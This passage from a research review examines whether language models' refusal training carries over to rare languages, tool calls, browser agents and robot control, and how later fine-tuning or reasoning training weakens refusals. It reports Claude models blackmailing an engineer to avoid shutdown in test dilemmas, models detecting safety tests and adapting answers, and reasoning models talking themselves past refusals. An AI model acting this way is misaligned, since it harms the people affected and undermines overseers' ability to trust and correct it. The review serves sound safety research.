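| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 63% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 48% | 6% | 7% | 84% |

The method closed about 85% of the gap for Gemma, 60% for Qwen and 30% for Llama. The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. Without them, Llama did worse with the method than without it, because a threshold that worked in the high-resource languages was wrong for the others. A few dozen examples are easy to collect, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build the same correction into training.

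The classifier and the added direction also raised refusal rates from 6–16% to 60–89% on a benchmark of harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages. Native speakers wrote some of these requests, and others are edited translations.

The remaining failures had different causes in Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, 94% occurred because the classifier mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, which better calibration might fix. In Qwen, 68% occurred after the classifier had correctly flagged the request and the method had added v. Amharic was the extreme case. The classifier flagged 84% of the harmful requests, but for 52% of all harmful requests, the method added v and Qwen still did not refuse.

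Aziz and colleagues count such cases as failures to turn a harmful classification into a refusal, but Qwen may also be unable to write a recognizable refusal in Amharic. It scored 26% on the Amharic exam questions, and in Dahir's test it answered none of the 50 harmless Somali requests helpfully. A grader with only two labels would record a garbled attempt to refuse as a non-refusal. If an Amharic speaker found that those replies were mostly nonsense, the remedy would be to teach Qwen more Amharic and then check its refusal training again.

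## Does refusal learned in conversation carry over to tools and robots?

Tools change what a model can do in response to a request, unlike encodings and rare languages, which change the form of the request. To use a tool, a language model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function (such as one that sends a payment) and fills in its inputs. Other software then runs the function. In tests from 2024 to 2026, models often made harmful tool calls in response to requests they refused in chat. Refusals dropped even more when leading models controlled a robot, but with robots it is harder to tell whether a model failed to refuse or didn't notice the danger.

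### The first tests of agents

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains 110 malicious tasks for agents, which are models that work through a task by calling tools and reading the results. Each task required two to eight simulated tools. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o refused 49% of the tasks and Mistral Large 2 refused 1%. GPT-4o scored 90% on the harmful tasks it accepted and 90% on harmless versions of the same tasks, so only its refusals limited the harm.

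The researchers also rewrote some of the tasks so that a model could complete them in text alone. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat versions, a gap of about 23 points. Three Claude models had gaps of about 7 points. The paper reports a sample of 76 tasks, but every percentage in the comparison is a multiple of 1/44, so the comparison may have used only 44, in which case a 7-point gap would be a difference of three tasks.

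*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap for models that operate a web browser. GPT-4o attempted 12% of 100 harmful behaviors in chat and 74% as a browser agent. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 changed least, attempting 11% and 10% as agents.

Kumar and colleagues tested tool use and long inputs separately as possible causes. Models given simple tools, such as a function for sending email, refused about as often as they did in chat. The same was true when a web page of about 25,000 tokens came before the request, except with Gemini 1.5. The researchers inferred that developers had already included simple tool calls in safety training, but not browsing, which combines long inputs with tools and many steps. If so, refusal training covered an older skill but not a newer one, as we would expect if safety lags behind capabilities. But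 the developers have not released their training data, so this is a guess.

Repeated prompting may also make agents less safe. Some agents refused and then acted anyway, and one based on o1-preview refused five times in a row before it started clicking. The agent software kept prompting the model for the next step, so the model had to refuse every time. If GPT-4o had a 12% chance of complying at each of ten steps, it would comply at least once in 72% of tasks, which is close to the 74% that Kumar and colleagues observed. The match is probably a coincidence, since a model's responses at successive steps are not independent. Still, an agent can be far less safe than a chatbot even if it is just as likely to refuse at each step.

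### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the most detailed comparison, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (October 2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts come in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, the same request with tools available, and the version with tools plus pressure or jailbreak-style wording. Half of the sets are harmless.

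Gupta and colleagues defined 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or filling in an approval field with text that bypasses approval, and checked each tool call against them with a short program instead of a grader. The program wrongly flagged only 1.4 to 3.4% of the harmless runs. A Claude model decided which chat replies were refusals.

Their main measure, conditioned divergence, covers only the requests that a model refused in chat. It is

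(requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B received 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and a version with tools. It refused 289 (75.3%) of the chat versions. When given tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 (51.9%) of those 289 requests. A developer who tested only the chat versions would have counted all 150 as successful refusals.

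The table shows results for all five models under ordinary wording. The last column, calculated from the paper's rates, gives the share of unsafe calls for requests that the model did not refuse in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
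| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Conditioned divergence ranged from 10% to 52%. Comparing the last two columns shows that a refusal in chat roughly halves the chance of an unsafe tool call for Llama and Gemma, so some of the refusal carries over. For Qwen, it lowers the chance only from 62% to 52%, so a refusal in chat is a weak predictor of whether Qwen will act on the request.

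Pressure raised Qwen's divergence from 52% to 66% and Mistral's from 29% to 35%, but it left Llama's and Command-R's unchanged and slightly lowered Gemma's. Safety reminders in the instructions before the user's request helped every model. Compared with neutral instructions, they brought Gemma from 25% to 3%, Llama from 37% to 11%, and Qwen from 63% to 39%. The models evidently had some ability to refuse in this setting that neutral instructions did not bring out.

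### Tools or wording?

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison changes the wording of the prompts as well as the availability of tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the other prompts name the tools to use. Naming a function comes close to telling the model to call it, so the wording, rather than the tools themselves, may have caused some of the unsafe calls.

An earlier study, *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), suggests that naming the tools in a prompt has little effect. It tested six leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on requests for private or restricted information. Half of the prompts named the tools, and the other half described only the goal. The wording made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, of about 10 points. All the prompts came with tools, however, so the experiment cannot show how the models would have answered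 in plain chat.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compared how models responded to the same prompts with and without tools. The models handled money transfers under a rule that banned payments over $1,000 and splitting payments to get around the limit. When it could only reply in text, Llama 3.1 70B never proposed breaking the rule. With a payment tool, it broke the rule or tried to in 63% of ordinary requests and in 85% of those that described the transfer ambiguously, for instance as an internal correction. Mistral 7B followed the rule in every ordinary request but violated it in 76% of the ambiguous ones.

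This study is the cleanest evidence that tools themselves make a difference, but it probably exaggerates the effect. A model without a payment tool can fail the text test only by recommending a payment. Some requests also required arithmetic, and a model that adds wrongly may exceed the limit by mistake. When the prompt described an emergency, Mistral's violation rate was 18% both with and without tools. The study also tests whether models follow a stated rule, which is not quite the same as recognizing a harmful request.

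Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often a model refused in words and made a forbidden tool call in the same interaction. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, and in 211 of those cases (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%. The researchers scored the last message of each interaction, after the calls had ended, so a model that looked up private records and then declined to share them would count as doing both. That is less alarming than a model that refuses while making the call. But opening the records was already forbidden, and if the call had made a payment, refusing afterward would not have reversed it.

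### Models that seldom act

A model that rarely calls tools will rarely make an unsafe call, just as a model that cannot read an encoding will rarely answer a harmful request written in it. Command-R has the lowest divergence in the table, but it called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Dividing each model's overall unsafe-call rate by its rate of calling tools for harmless requests gives a crude correction, with results of 0.28 for Command-R, 0.35 for Llama and 0.82 for Qwen. Command-R then looks about as safe as Llama instead of more than twice as safe, and Qwen still looks much less safe than both.

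Cartagena and Teixeira found the same problem among leading models. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of interactions, while the other five models did so in 21 to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls at all in 74% of interactions. In interactions with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time. They conclude that Claude's advantage comes mostly from a tendency to avoid tools.

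That conclusion may be too harsh. The right response to most of these requests was to make no call, so most of the calls the model did make were bound to be forbidden. Avoiding tools is a flaw only if the model also avoids them for harmless requests, so the harmless call rate is especially important here.

### A weaker signal to refuse

Gupta and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each of the five models from its chat requests, much as Aziz and colleagues did for languages. In every model except Llama, the activation along this direction was weaker when the prompt included tools. In all five, a weaker activation predicted an unsafe tool call, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86.

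To test whether the weaker signal fully explained the unsafe calls, the researchers reran the prompts with tools and set the activation along the refusal direction to its value in the matching chat prompt. This removed 24% of Qwen's unsafe calls, 20% of Mistral's, 34% of Command-R's, 13% of Llama's and 90% of Gemma's. In most of these cases the model made no call instead of a safe one, and 80 to 96% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe.

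Increasing the activation further was no better, because in Mistral and Llama the setting that eliminated nearly all unsafe calls also eliminated 87 to 90% of the harmless ones. The direction seems to influence whether a model acts but to have little effect on what it does then.

Some of the missing explanation may lie elsewhere in the models, but the direction may also be a poor measure of refusal. Removing it should make a model refuse less. It did so in Command-R, Mistral and Llama, but Qwen's refusal rate in chat rose from 78% to 94%, and Gemma's also rose. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves harmless answers mostly unchanged, and Command-R had only about 36 unsafe calls to repair. Llama made unsafe calls for 29% of harmful requests in the main experiment but 61% in the sample used for the repair, so its 13% is hard to interpret. The intervention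 clearly repairs only part of the problem, and it is uncertain how much of the problem comes from a weakened tendency to refuse.

### What Anthropic found in its own training data

Anthropic could check whether its own safety training covered tools, something outside researchers can only guess at. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the training meant to make the company's Claude 4 models harmless consisted of conversations without tools.

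That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. Once Claude 4 models worked as agents, it was not.

The research was prompted by models' behavior in fictional dilemmas, not by their answers to harmful requests. In these dilemmas, which Anthropic had used as tests, an agent could reach its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of training had accidentally taught this behavior. They concluded that the main cause was that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models acted the way pretraining had taught them an AI in such a story behaves.

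This is the best available evidence for mismatched generalization, an explanation Wei and colleagues could confirm only indirectly. It also fits the idea of a lag unusually well, because the models had learned to act as agents while their safety training still covered only chat.

In one experiment, researchers tested the gap in coverage directly by adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to training conversations that contained harmful requests. The requests did not change, and the tools were no use for them. Models trained on a mixture that included these versions improved faster on the dilemmas, by a small but significant amount. Because the tools and instructions changed together, the experiment does not show how much the tools contributed.

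But safety training can affect how agents behave even if it doesn't include tools. In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. These conversations involved no tools and no decisions by the model itself, yet training on them reduced the rate of unethical actions to about 1%. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%.

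Chat training may carry over poorly more because it teaches a narrow response than because it consists of chat. A model that has learned to apologize when it sees a certain kind of question can't use that when choosing which function to call, whereas a model that has learned why an action is wrong can use that in both settings. The evidence for this comes from one company's models and from dilemmas, so the experiment would be worth repeating with the matched requests of Gupta and colleagues.

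### From tool calls to a robot arm

Steering a robot is a newer skill for language models than calling a function. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, October 2026) used a benchmark called RoboHarm to test seven leading general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a robot with two arms. None of the models had been trained specifically for these tasks.

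The experiment has five tasks, each with a few objects on a table. One asks the robot to stab a baby doll, although the instruction does not mention the doll. The others sound like chores, but carrying them out would put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster, a lithium power bank in water, or bleach and ammonia in the same cup. The researchers kept the models and tasks the same and changed only how the models responded, first in text and then by controlling a simulated robot.

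| What the model does | Refused |
|---|---|
| Gives a user step-by-step instructions in text | 73% |
| Writes a plan in text, told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Writes a program for the robot, without seeing images | 25% |
| Watches through cameras and directs the grippers | 19% |
| Does the same with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Watches through cameras and sets the joint angles | 19% |

In the second row, models told that they controlled a robot refused more often than when a user asked for instructions, so being told this does not by itself make them comply. Refusals fell once the models had to produce something that would move the robot. Most of the fall had already happened in the third row, where the models saw no images, so trouble interpreting images cannot be the main reason for it.

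The list of objects is a more direct control. In the text versions, the prompt named the objects, for instance as a can of compressed air, whereas a camera-guided model had to recognize the can itself. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the camera-guided models the same list, which made no difference to the overall refusal rate. With the list, the models that planned in text refused the burner task in 51 of 70 samples, the toaster task in 53 and the power bank task in 68. The models that directed the grippers never refused any of the three.

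Six of the models then controlled the physical robot. When they directed the grippers, they refused 18% of 612 trials, almost the same rate as in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every text request and GPT-6 Sol 76% of them, but neither refused any of their 201 physical trials. Models that set joint angles refused more often on the physical robot, in 41% of 252 trials, partly because GPT-6 Astra often declined the toaster task on the grounds that it could not check whether the toaster was unplugged.

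The 18% combines tasks with very different refusal rates. When they directed the grippers, the models refused to stab the doll in 70 of 118 physical trials. They refused the burner and power bank tasks in only 8 of 254, and never refused the toaster task in 120. The doll task also showed a gap in the opposite direction, with less refusal in text than in physical control. Both Claude models gave a user instructions for stabbing the doll every time in text, yet camera-guided models as a group refused that task more than any other.

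### Missing safety or a missed danger?

A person who asks a chatbot for something harmful usually names the harm. On a robot, the instruction can be harmless as written, and the danger lies in the scene. A model can therefore fail in two places, which the earlier equation for unsafe answers combined. Let H be the chance that the model notices the danger, and R the chance that it refuses once it has noticed. The chance of an unsafe action is then roughly

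U = C × (1 − H × R)

where C is the chance that the model can carry out the instruction. A refusal rate reveals only the product of H and R. The models refused about 3% of the burner and power bank trials. If they would refuse 80% of the dangers they noticed, they noticed about 4% of them. If they noticed every danger, they refused 3% of the time. These two cases would call for very different training.

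The transcripts from the physical robot help separate them. For the burner, they point to H. In 174 runs where models complied, they never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models bring up those dangers when asked in text. Claude Opus 5.5 usually called the object a spray can in its first note and carried on. Sun and colleagues call this a failure of reasoning, because the model names the object but does not work out what will happen to it. In the pouring task, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour in 18 of those 21.

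Other failures came earlier, in perception. GPT-6 Sol never recognized the doll as a doll or even as human-shaped, and described it as a white object resembling a bag. Models also seemed to check for danger only at the start. Only 12 of 214 refusals came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the crucial detail had already been visible in the first image.

Some refusals depended on the model not seeing clearly. Models asked to stab the doll refused before moving in 69 cases, 35 of them because the doll might be a real infant. Better vision would remove that doubt, and the model might then comply. In another 22 cases, the models objected to what the act represented, which would not depend on how well they could see.

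The clearest failure of R is GPT-5.6 Sol's treatment of the doll. On the physical robot, it correctly identified the doll in three attempts and stabbed it anyway. Given the list of objects, it refused this task in every text sample, but in simulation it worked out that the doll was the target and attempted the stab in every trial. Sun and colleagues classify this as a failure of alignment. The model was inconsistent whether one thinks it should have refused or, since stabbing a doll harms nobody, complied.

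Missed dangers therefore seem to explain more of RoboHarm's failures than a willingness to do harm, at least for the tasks that sound like chores. The models used their knowledge of these dangers in text, but the list of objects did not prompt them to use it when they moved the robot. Training that improves a model's grip or aim would raise C without raising H. A model that can identify the danger of exploding cans in text but misses it while controlling a robot would then become more dangerous as its control improved.

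A model may also have noticed something that its transcript doesn't mention, because models do not write down everything that affects their choices. Researchers could test for this by stopping the model just before it moves, showing it the same images, and asking what could go wrong. If it named the explosion, the remedy would be to make it check for dangers before acting. Otherwise, it would need a better understanding of physical scenes.

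RoboHarm does not yet show how the gap changes over time, because all seven models date from 2026. It also uses only one wording per task and five simulated trials for each combination of model, task and interface. Running the same tests on the next few generations of models would show whether refusals catch up with robot control.

### When a model suspects a test

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use, an assumption that is getting weaker. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI also says that its newer models can often detect tests and may give the answers that evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly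 detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

Sun and colleagues expect models that suspect a test to refuse more, so the true refusal rate on robots may be below 18%. The effect on the gap between chat and robots is less clear. A blunt harmful question in chat looks a lot like a published benchmark, perhaps more than a table with a can and a burner does. If suspicion is stronger in chat, it inflates the chat refusal rate more than the robot rate, and the gap in ordinary use would be smaller than the tests suggest.

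A model might also refuse less often if it suspects the scene is a simulation, reasoning that nothing it does there can hurt anyone. Models directing the grippers refused at nearly the same rate in simulation (19%) and on the physical robot (18%), which counts somewhat against this explanation, although a doll next to a knife looks staged in either setting.

Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so the models could not have read about them. A model could still guess that an unfamiliar dilemma is a test. Researchers could compare refusal rates in each setting between runs in which a model mentions a possible test and runs in which it does not, to see whether suspicion changes refusal most in chat, with tools or in robots.

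## Within one training run, does safety appear after capability?

Checkpoints from a single training run can show whether a model learned a skill before it learned to refuse harmful uses of it, which the tests with tools and robots couldn't show because they compared finished models. Results from the checkpoints tested so far suggest that models start to represent the difference between harmful and harmless text during pretraining, and start refusing in the first stage of post-training. Later training, even on harmless material, often weakens the refusals. But no published study seems to have tracked both a skill and the refusal of harmful requests that use it across the same checkpoints.

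### What classifiers can read during pretraining

Base models seldom refuse anything, so counting refusals during pretraining reveals little. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined activations instead in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*. They ran labeled sentences through 360 checkpoints from the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model and recorded the last token's activations in all 32 layers. For each dataset, they fitted a separate linear classifier to every layer of every checkpoint, which checks whether a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. They fitted each classifier on four fifths of the sentences and tested it on the rest.

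Four of the five datasets covered truthfulness, toxic statements about minorities, privacy and stereotypes. The fifth came from a collection used to study sentiment, but the classifier only had to tell original sentences from copies in which some letters had changed case. On all five, accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated. It was highest in the middle layers.

A classifier can read a distinction from a model even if the model's behavior doesn't depend on it, because researchers supply the labels and the fitting procedure finds whatever weights separate them. Pretraining can also teach a model to recognize toxic text without teaching it to avoid such text, because recognizing a hateful forum helps the model predict the next hateful post.

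Researchers can use such a distinction to change a model's answers, though. Qian and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and added it to the activations of the finished chat model. The share of truthful answers on one benchmark rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% when the direction was computed from the chat model itself. The chat model evidently contained information about truth that it mostly didn't use in its answers.

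The early plateau may reflect the datasets as much as the model. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that on many public safety datasets, classifiers either do well from the wording alone or run out of labeled examples before they stop improving. They built pairs of statements that differ only in the words that decide the label, and used them to test checkpoints of Olmo 3. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the error (1 − AUC) fell from 0.29 after 10,000 steps to 0.15 at the end of the main pretraining stage and 0.11 in the released base model. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations lowered it to about 0.10, and the later stages hardly changed it.

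Models therefore keep learning the harder distinctions long after the easy ones are readable. Wu and Wei ran these checkpoint tests only on truth, so it is unclear when in pretraining a model learns to recognize a harmful request that contains no telltale words.

### Refusal arrives in post-training

Models already represent harmfulness by the end of pretraining. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with the assistants built from them. Classifiers could separate harmful from harmless requests in the base models, and they did not do systematically better after post-training.

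What changed was how strongly the models turned this information into a refusal. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running list of numbers from which the model finally chooses its next word. Weng and colleagues converted that list into scores for words at every step and calculated

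refusal evidence = log(total weight on refusal words) − log(total weight on compliance words)

They then measured how much each part of each layer raised this number for harmful requests compared with harmless ones. The contribution of the MLPs increased after post-training in all 18 pairs. It also shifted toward the end of the network. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive contribution before post-training and 64% after it. The main comparison used different input formats for base models and assistants, but the increase remained in all six pairs they retested with identical input.

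*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) narrows down the stage at which this happens. Labunets tested the base version of OLMo 2 1B and four later checkpoints on 60 plainly harmful requests, computing a refusal direction at each checkpoint and removing it from the activations. The base model rarely refused, and removing the direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every request, and removing the direction suppressed some of these refusals. Removing it suppressed more of them after preference tuning and reinforcement learning, although the direction had barely changed.

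That stronger effect means that the later checkpoints relied more heavily on one direction to refuse, not that they were safer. The model already refused almost all of the 60 easy requests, so the test could not have shown much improvement. Labunets also warns that the checkpoints differ in data, training objective and optimization history, so the comparison cannot isolate what any one stage caused.

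In a larger test, the later training stages made a model less safe. The test, reported in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, covers two branches of Olmo 3 7B, one for ordinary chat (Instruct) and one for long reasoning (Think). The table shows the share of harmful requests on two benchmarks that got an unsafe final answer.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
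| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning then raised the unsafe-response rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench, but neither final model was as safe as the Instruct model had been after supervised fine-tuning. As training continued, the Instruct model's unsafe answers to AILuminate's 1,200 requests rose from about 58 to about 118, although it had mostly been refusing these requests.

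The same study also tested models that skipped the earlier post-training stages and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which roughly shows what happens when a model learns to be useful without learning to refuse. The version trained on general tasks gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 39.0% for the base model. The other versions had lower rates than the base model: 10.3% for the one trained to follow precise instructions, 25.7% for code and 35.1% for mathematics. These lower rates could reflect either caution or poor answers, and one can't tell which without knowing how often each version answered harmless requests sensibly.

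### The training method matters too

How well a model learns to refuse by the end of a training stage depends on how developers teach it. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 harmless requests and 4,000 from a safety dataset. The second added written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference tuning.

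The first two columns give unsafe-response rates for disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and for a mixture of direct and disguised ones (StrongREJECT). The last column gives refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
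| Supervised with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Supervised with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

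After plain supervised fine-tuning, Llama refused most of the harmless requests that sounded alarming but still answered a third of the harmful ones in StrongREJECT, so it had learned to refuse without learning which requests to refuse. Adding reasoning reduced both errors, most clearly in Gemma, which then refused almost no harmless requests. It helped much less with the disguised requests in WildJailbreak.

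ORPO was the safest method overall, but some of its advantage may come from its training data. It needs pairs of answers, so the researchers trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts built from the safety dataset.

In the table, these supervised checkpoints show a large gain in safety on StrongREJECT but a small one on WildJailbreak. This difference is a reason not to treat the appearance of refusal as a single event when studying its timing.

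### When the new skill comes after the refusals

Models often get more training after their safety training. Companies fine-tune chat models on their own data, and developers turn them into reasoning models. This later training may weaken a model's refusals even if the new data contains nothing harmful.

Fine-tuning a chat model often weakens its refusal of harmful requests, even when the training data is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 34 to 59% after light fine-tuning on general instructions or coding tasks.

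The type of data made a large difference. Light fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 fine-tunes of the seven models in the main experiment. Fine-tuning on arithmetic word problems or medical exam questions seldom weakened them. A plausible reason is that a model trained on instruction data learns to answer whatever it is asked, while one trained on arithmetic problems learns a narrower habit.

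To test whether the models could still recognize harm, the researchers fitted classifiers on each original model and applied them, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions. At the last token before the answer, however, the distance between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size where refusals had weakened, compared with 87% where refusals had held up. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

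Some of this shift is unrelated to safety, since a classifier for request length also got worse at that token. The near-perfect separation is also partly due to the choice of requests. On requests from other collections, the classifiers were less accurate even in the original models, and at the end of the request they kept 84% of their separation in the versions with weakened refusals. The claim that recognition survives intact is therefore slightly too strong, though the contrast between the two positions remained.

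Cao and colleagues also saved checkpoints during some of the runs. In those that ended with weakened refusals, most of the internal change had happened by step 25 of 200, after about 200 training examples. By then, compliance with harmful requests had risen 9 points out of an eventual 22. A developer who tests refusals only at the end of fine-tuning will therefore not detect the decline until it has already happened.

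### Models that talk themselves into complying

Developers often add reasoning to a model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) tested nine open reasoning models trained on subjects such as mathematics, science and code. The models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests before this training, and to between 60% and 95% afterward. These figures include some fairly mild answers, because the researchers counted any answer rated 2 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5 as unsafe.

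The requests were in plain English and contained no jailbreak, but in many cases the models supplied their own by assuming a legitimate purpose. One model, asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, wrote that this was a serious crime, then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, and went on to help. Others concluded that a request must be for a story or for education. Yong and Bach found none of the phrases that usually express such assumptions in the training data of s1.1, a family of models that developed this behavior from training on only 1,000 reasoning examples.

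In more than 85% of these cases, the model had stated in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. Three of the reasoning models also labeled 95 to 99% of the requests unsafe when asked directly. This second result is weaker than it looks because every request in the test was harmful, so a model that always replied "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

The excuses seem to affect whether the model complies. Yong and Bach stopped the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model at a sentence containing an excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences raised a measure of compliance in the activations by 3.1 on average and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed each measure by 0.2 or less. When the researchers raised perceived harm again after an excuse, the model refused more often.

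But excuses accounted for only 20 to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. The compliance measure was also much higher by the end of the request, before s1.1 had started reasoning. Reasoning training had made the model more willing to help from the start, and the excuses added to that willingness.

A small amount of safety data prevented the problem. Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter model with 50 examples of reasoning about safety added to the other 1,000. It then refused over 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe replies still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway.

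### How general is the decline?

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open models and concluded that post-training for reasoning, especially distillation, tends to weaken safety. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, in this case the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In the most striking example, Llama-3.1-70B's unsafe-response rate on one benchmark rose from 7.9% to 58.6% under an attack that added text to the end of each request, so the result does not show how the model treats plain requests.

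Several of the distilled models are poor evidence of a decline because DeepSeek made them from base models that had never had refusal training, so they had little safety behavior to lose. Distillation also did not always make models less safe. Under the same kind of attack on SORRY-Bench, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses to 16.1% of requests and its distilled counterpart to 9.0%.

The three safest models in the comparison were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model unsafe if its developer also trains it for safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) even concludes that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards can improve reasoning without harming safety. That can't be true of every training method, since two of the models Yong and Bach tested had learned to reason only through reinforcement learning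 and still became unsafe.

Some models can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same parameters, so comparing the two modes rules out differences in training. Li and colleagues tested four such models on SORRY-Bench and found that, on average, 16.3% of responses were unsafe with reasoning and 9.3% without. But they counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. With reasoning, only 10.8% of final answers were unsafe, so most of the difference came from the reasoning text, which many commercial services hide from users. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* likewise found that turning on reasoning in four Qwen3 models raised the rate of unsafe final answers by only 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.

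### Lag or erosion?

In a safety lag, a model still refuses plain harmful requests but answers harmful ones made through a new skill, whereas in an erosion of safety it starts answering plain requests that it used to refuse. Looking only at the safety gap can obscure an erosion. If refusal of plain requests falls from 95% to 60% while refusal of requests made through the skill stays at 50%, the gap shrinks from 45 points to 10, even though the model has become less safe.

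By this standard, Cao and colleagues observed erosion. Their models initially refused plain English requests, but stopped refusing them after training that didn't teach the models to receive requests in any new way. The rise in unsafe answers during the later stages of Olmo 3 Instruct's training is also erosion.

Self-jailbreaking is mostly erosion, with an element of lag. Here too, the models used to refuse the requests. But their original refusal training taught them to decline immediately, so it may not have covered the reasoning they later learned to do before answering. Weng and colleagues found that in six reasoning models, the evidence for refusal stayed weak throughout the reasoning and jumped only where the answer began. Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which reasoning models became much safer when researchers stopped them from reasoning, which suggests that learning to reason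 had not erased their refusal training.

Neither process requires a model to forget what is harmful. Outside safety, too, a model can keep information but stop acting on it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a version of Olmo 3 7B through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling items from a prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while a classifier's accuracy at reading those items from the model's activations showed no clear trend.

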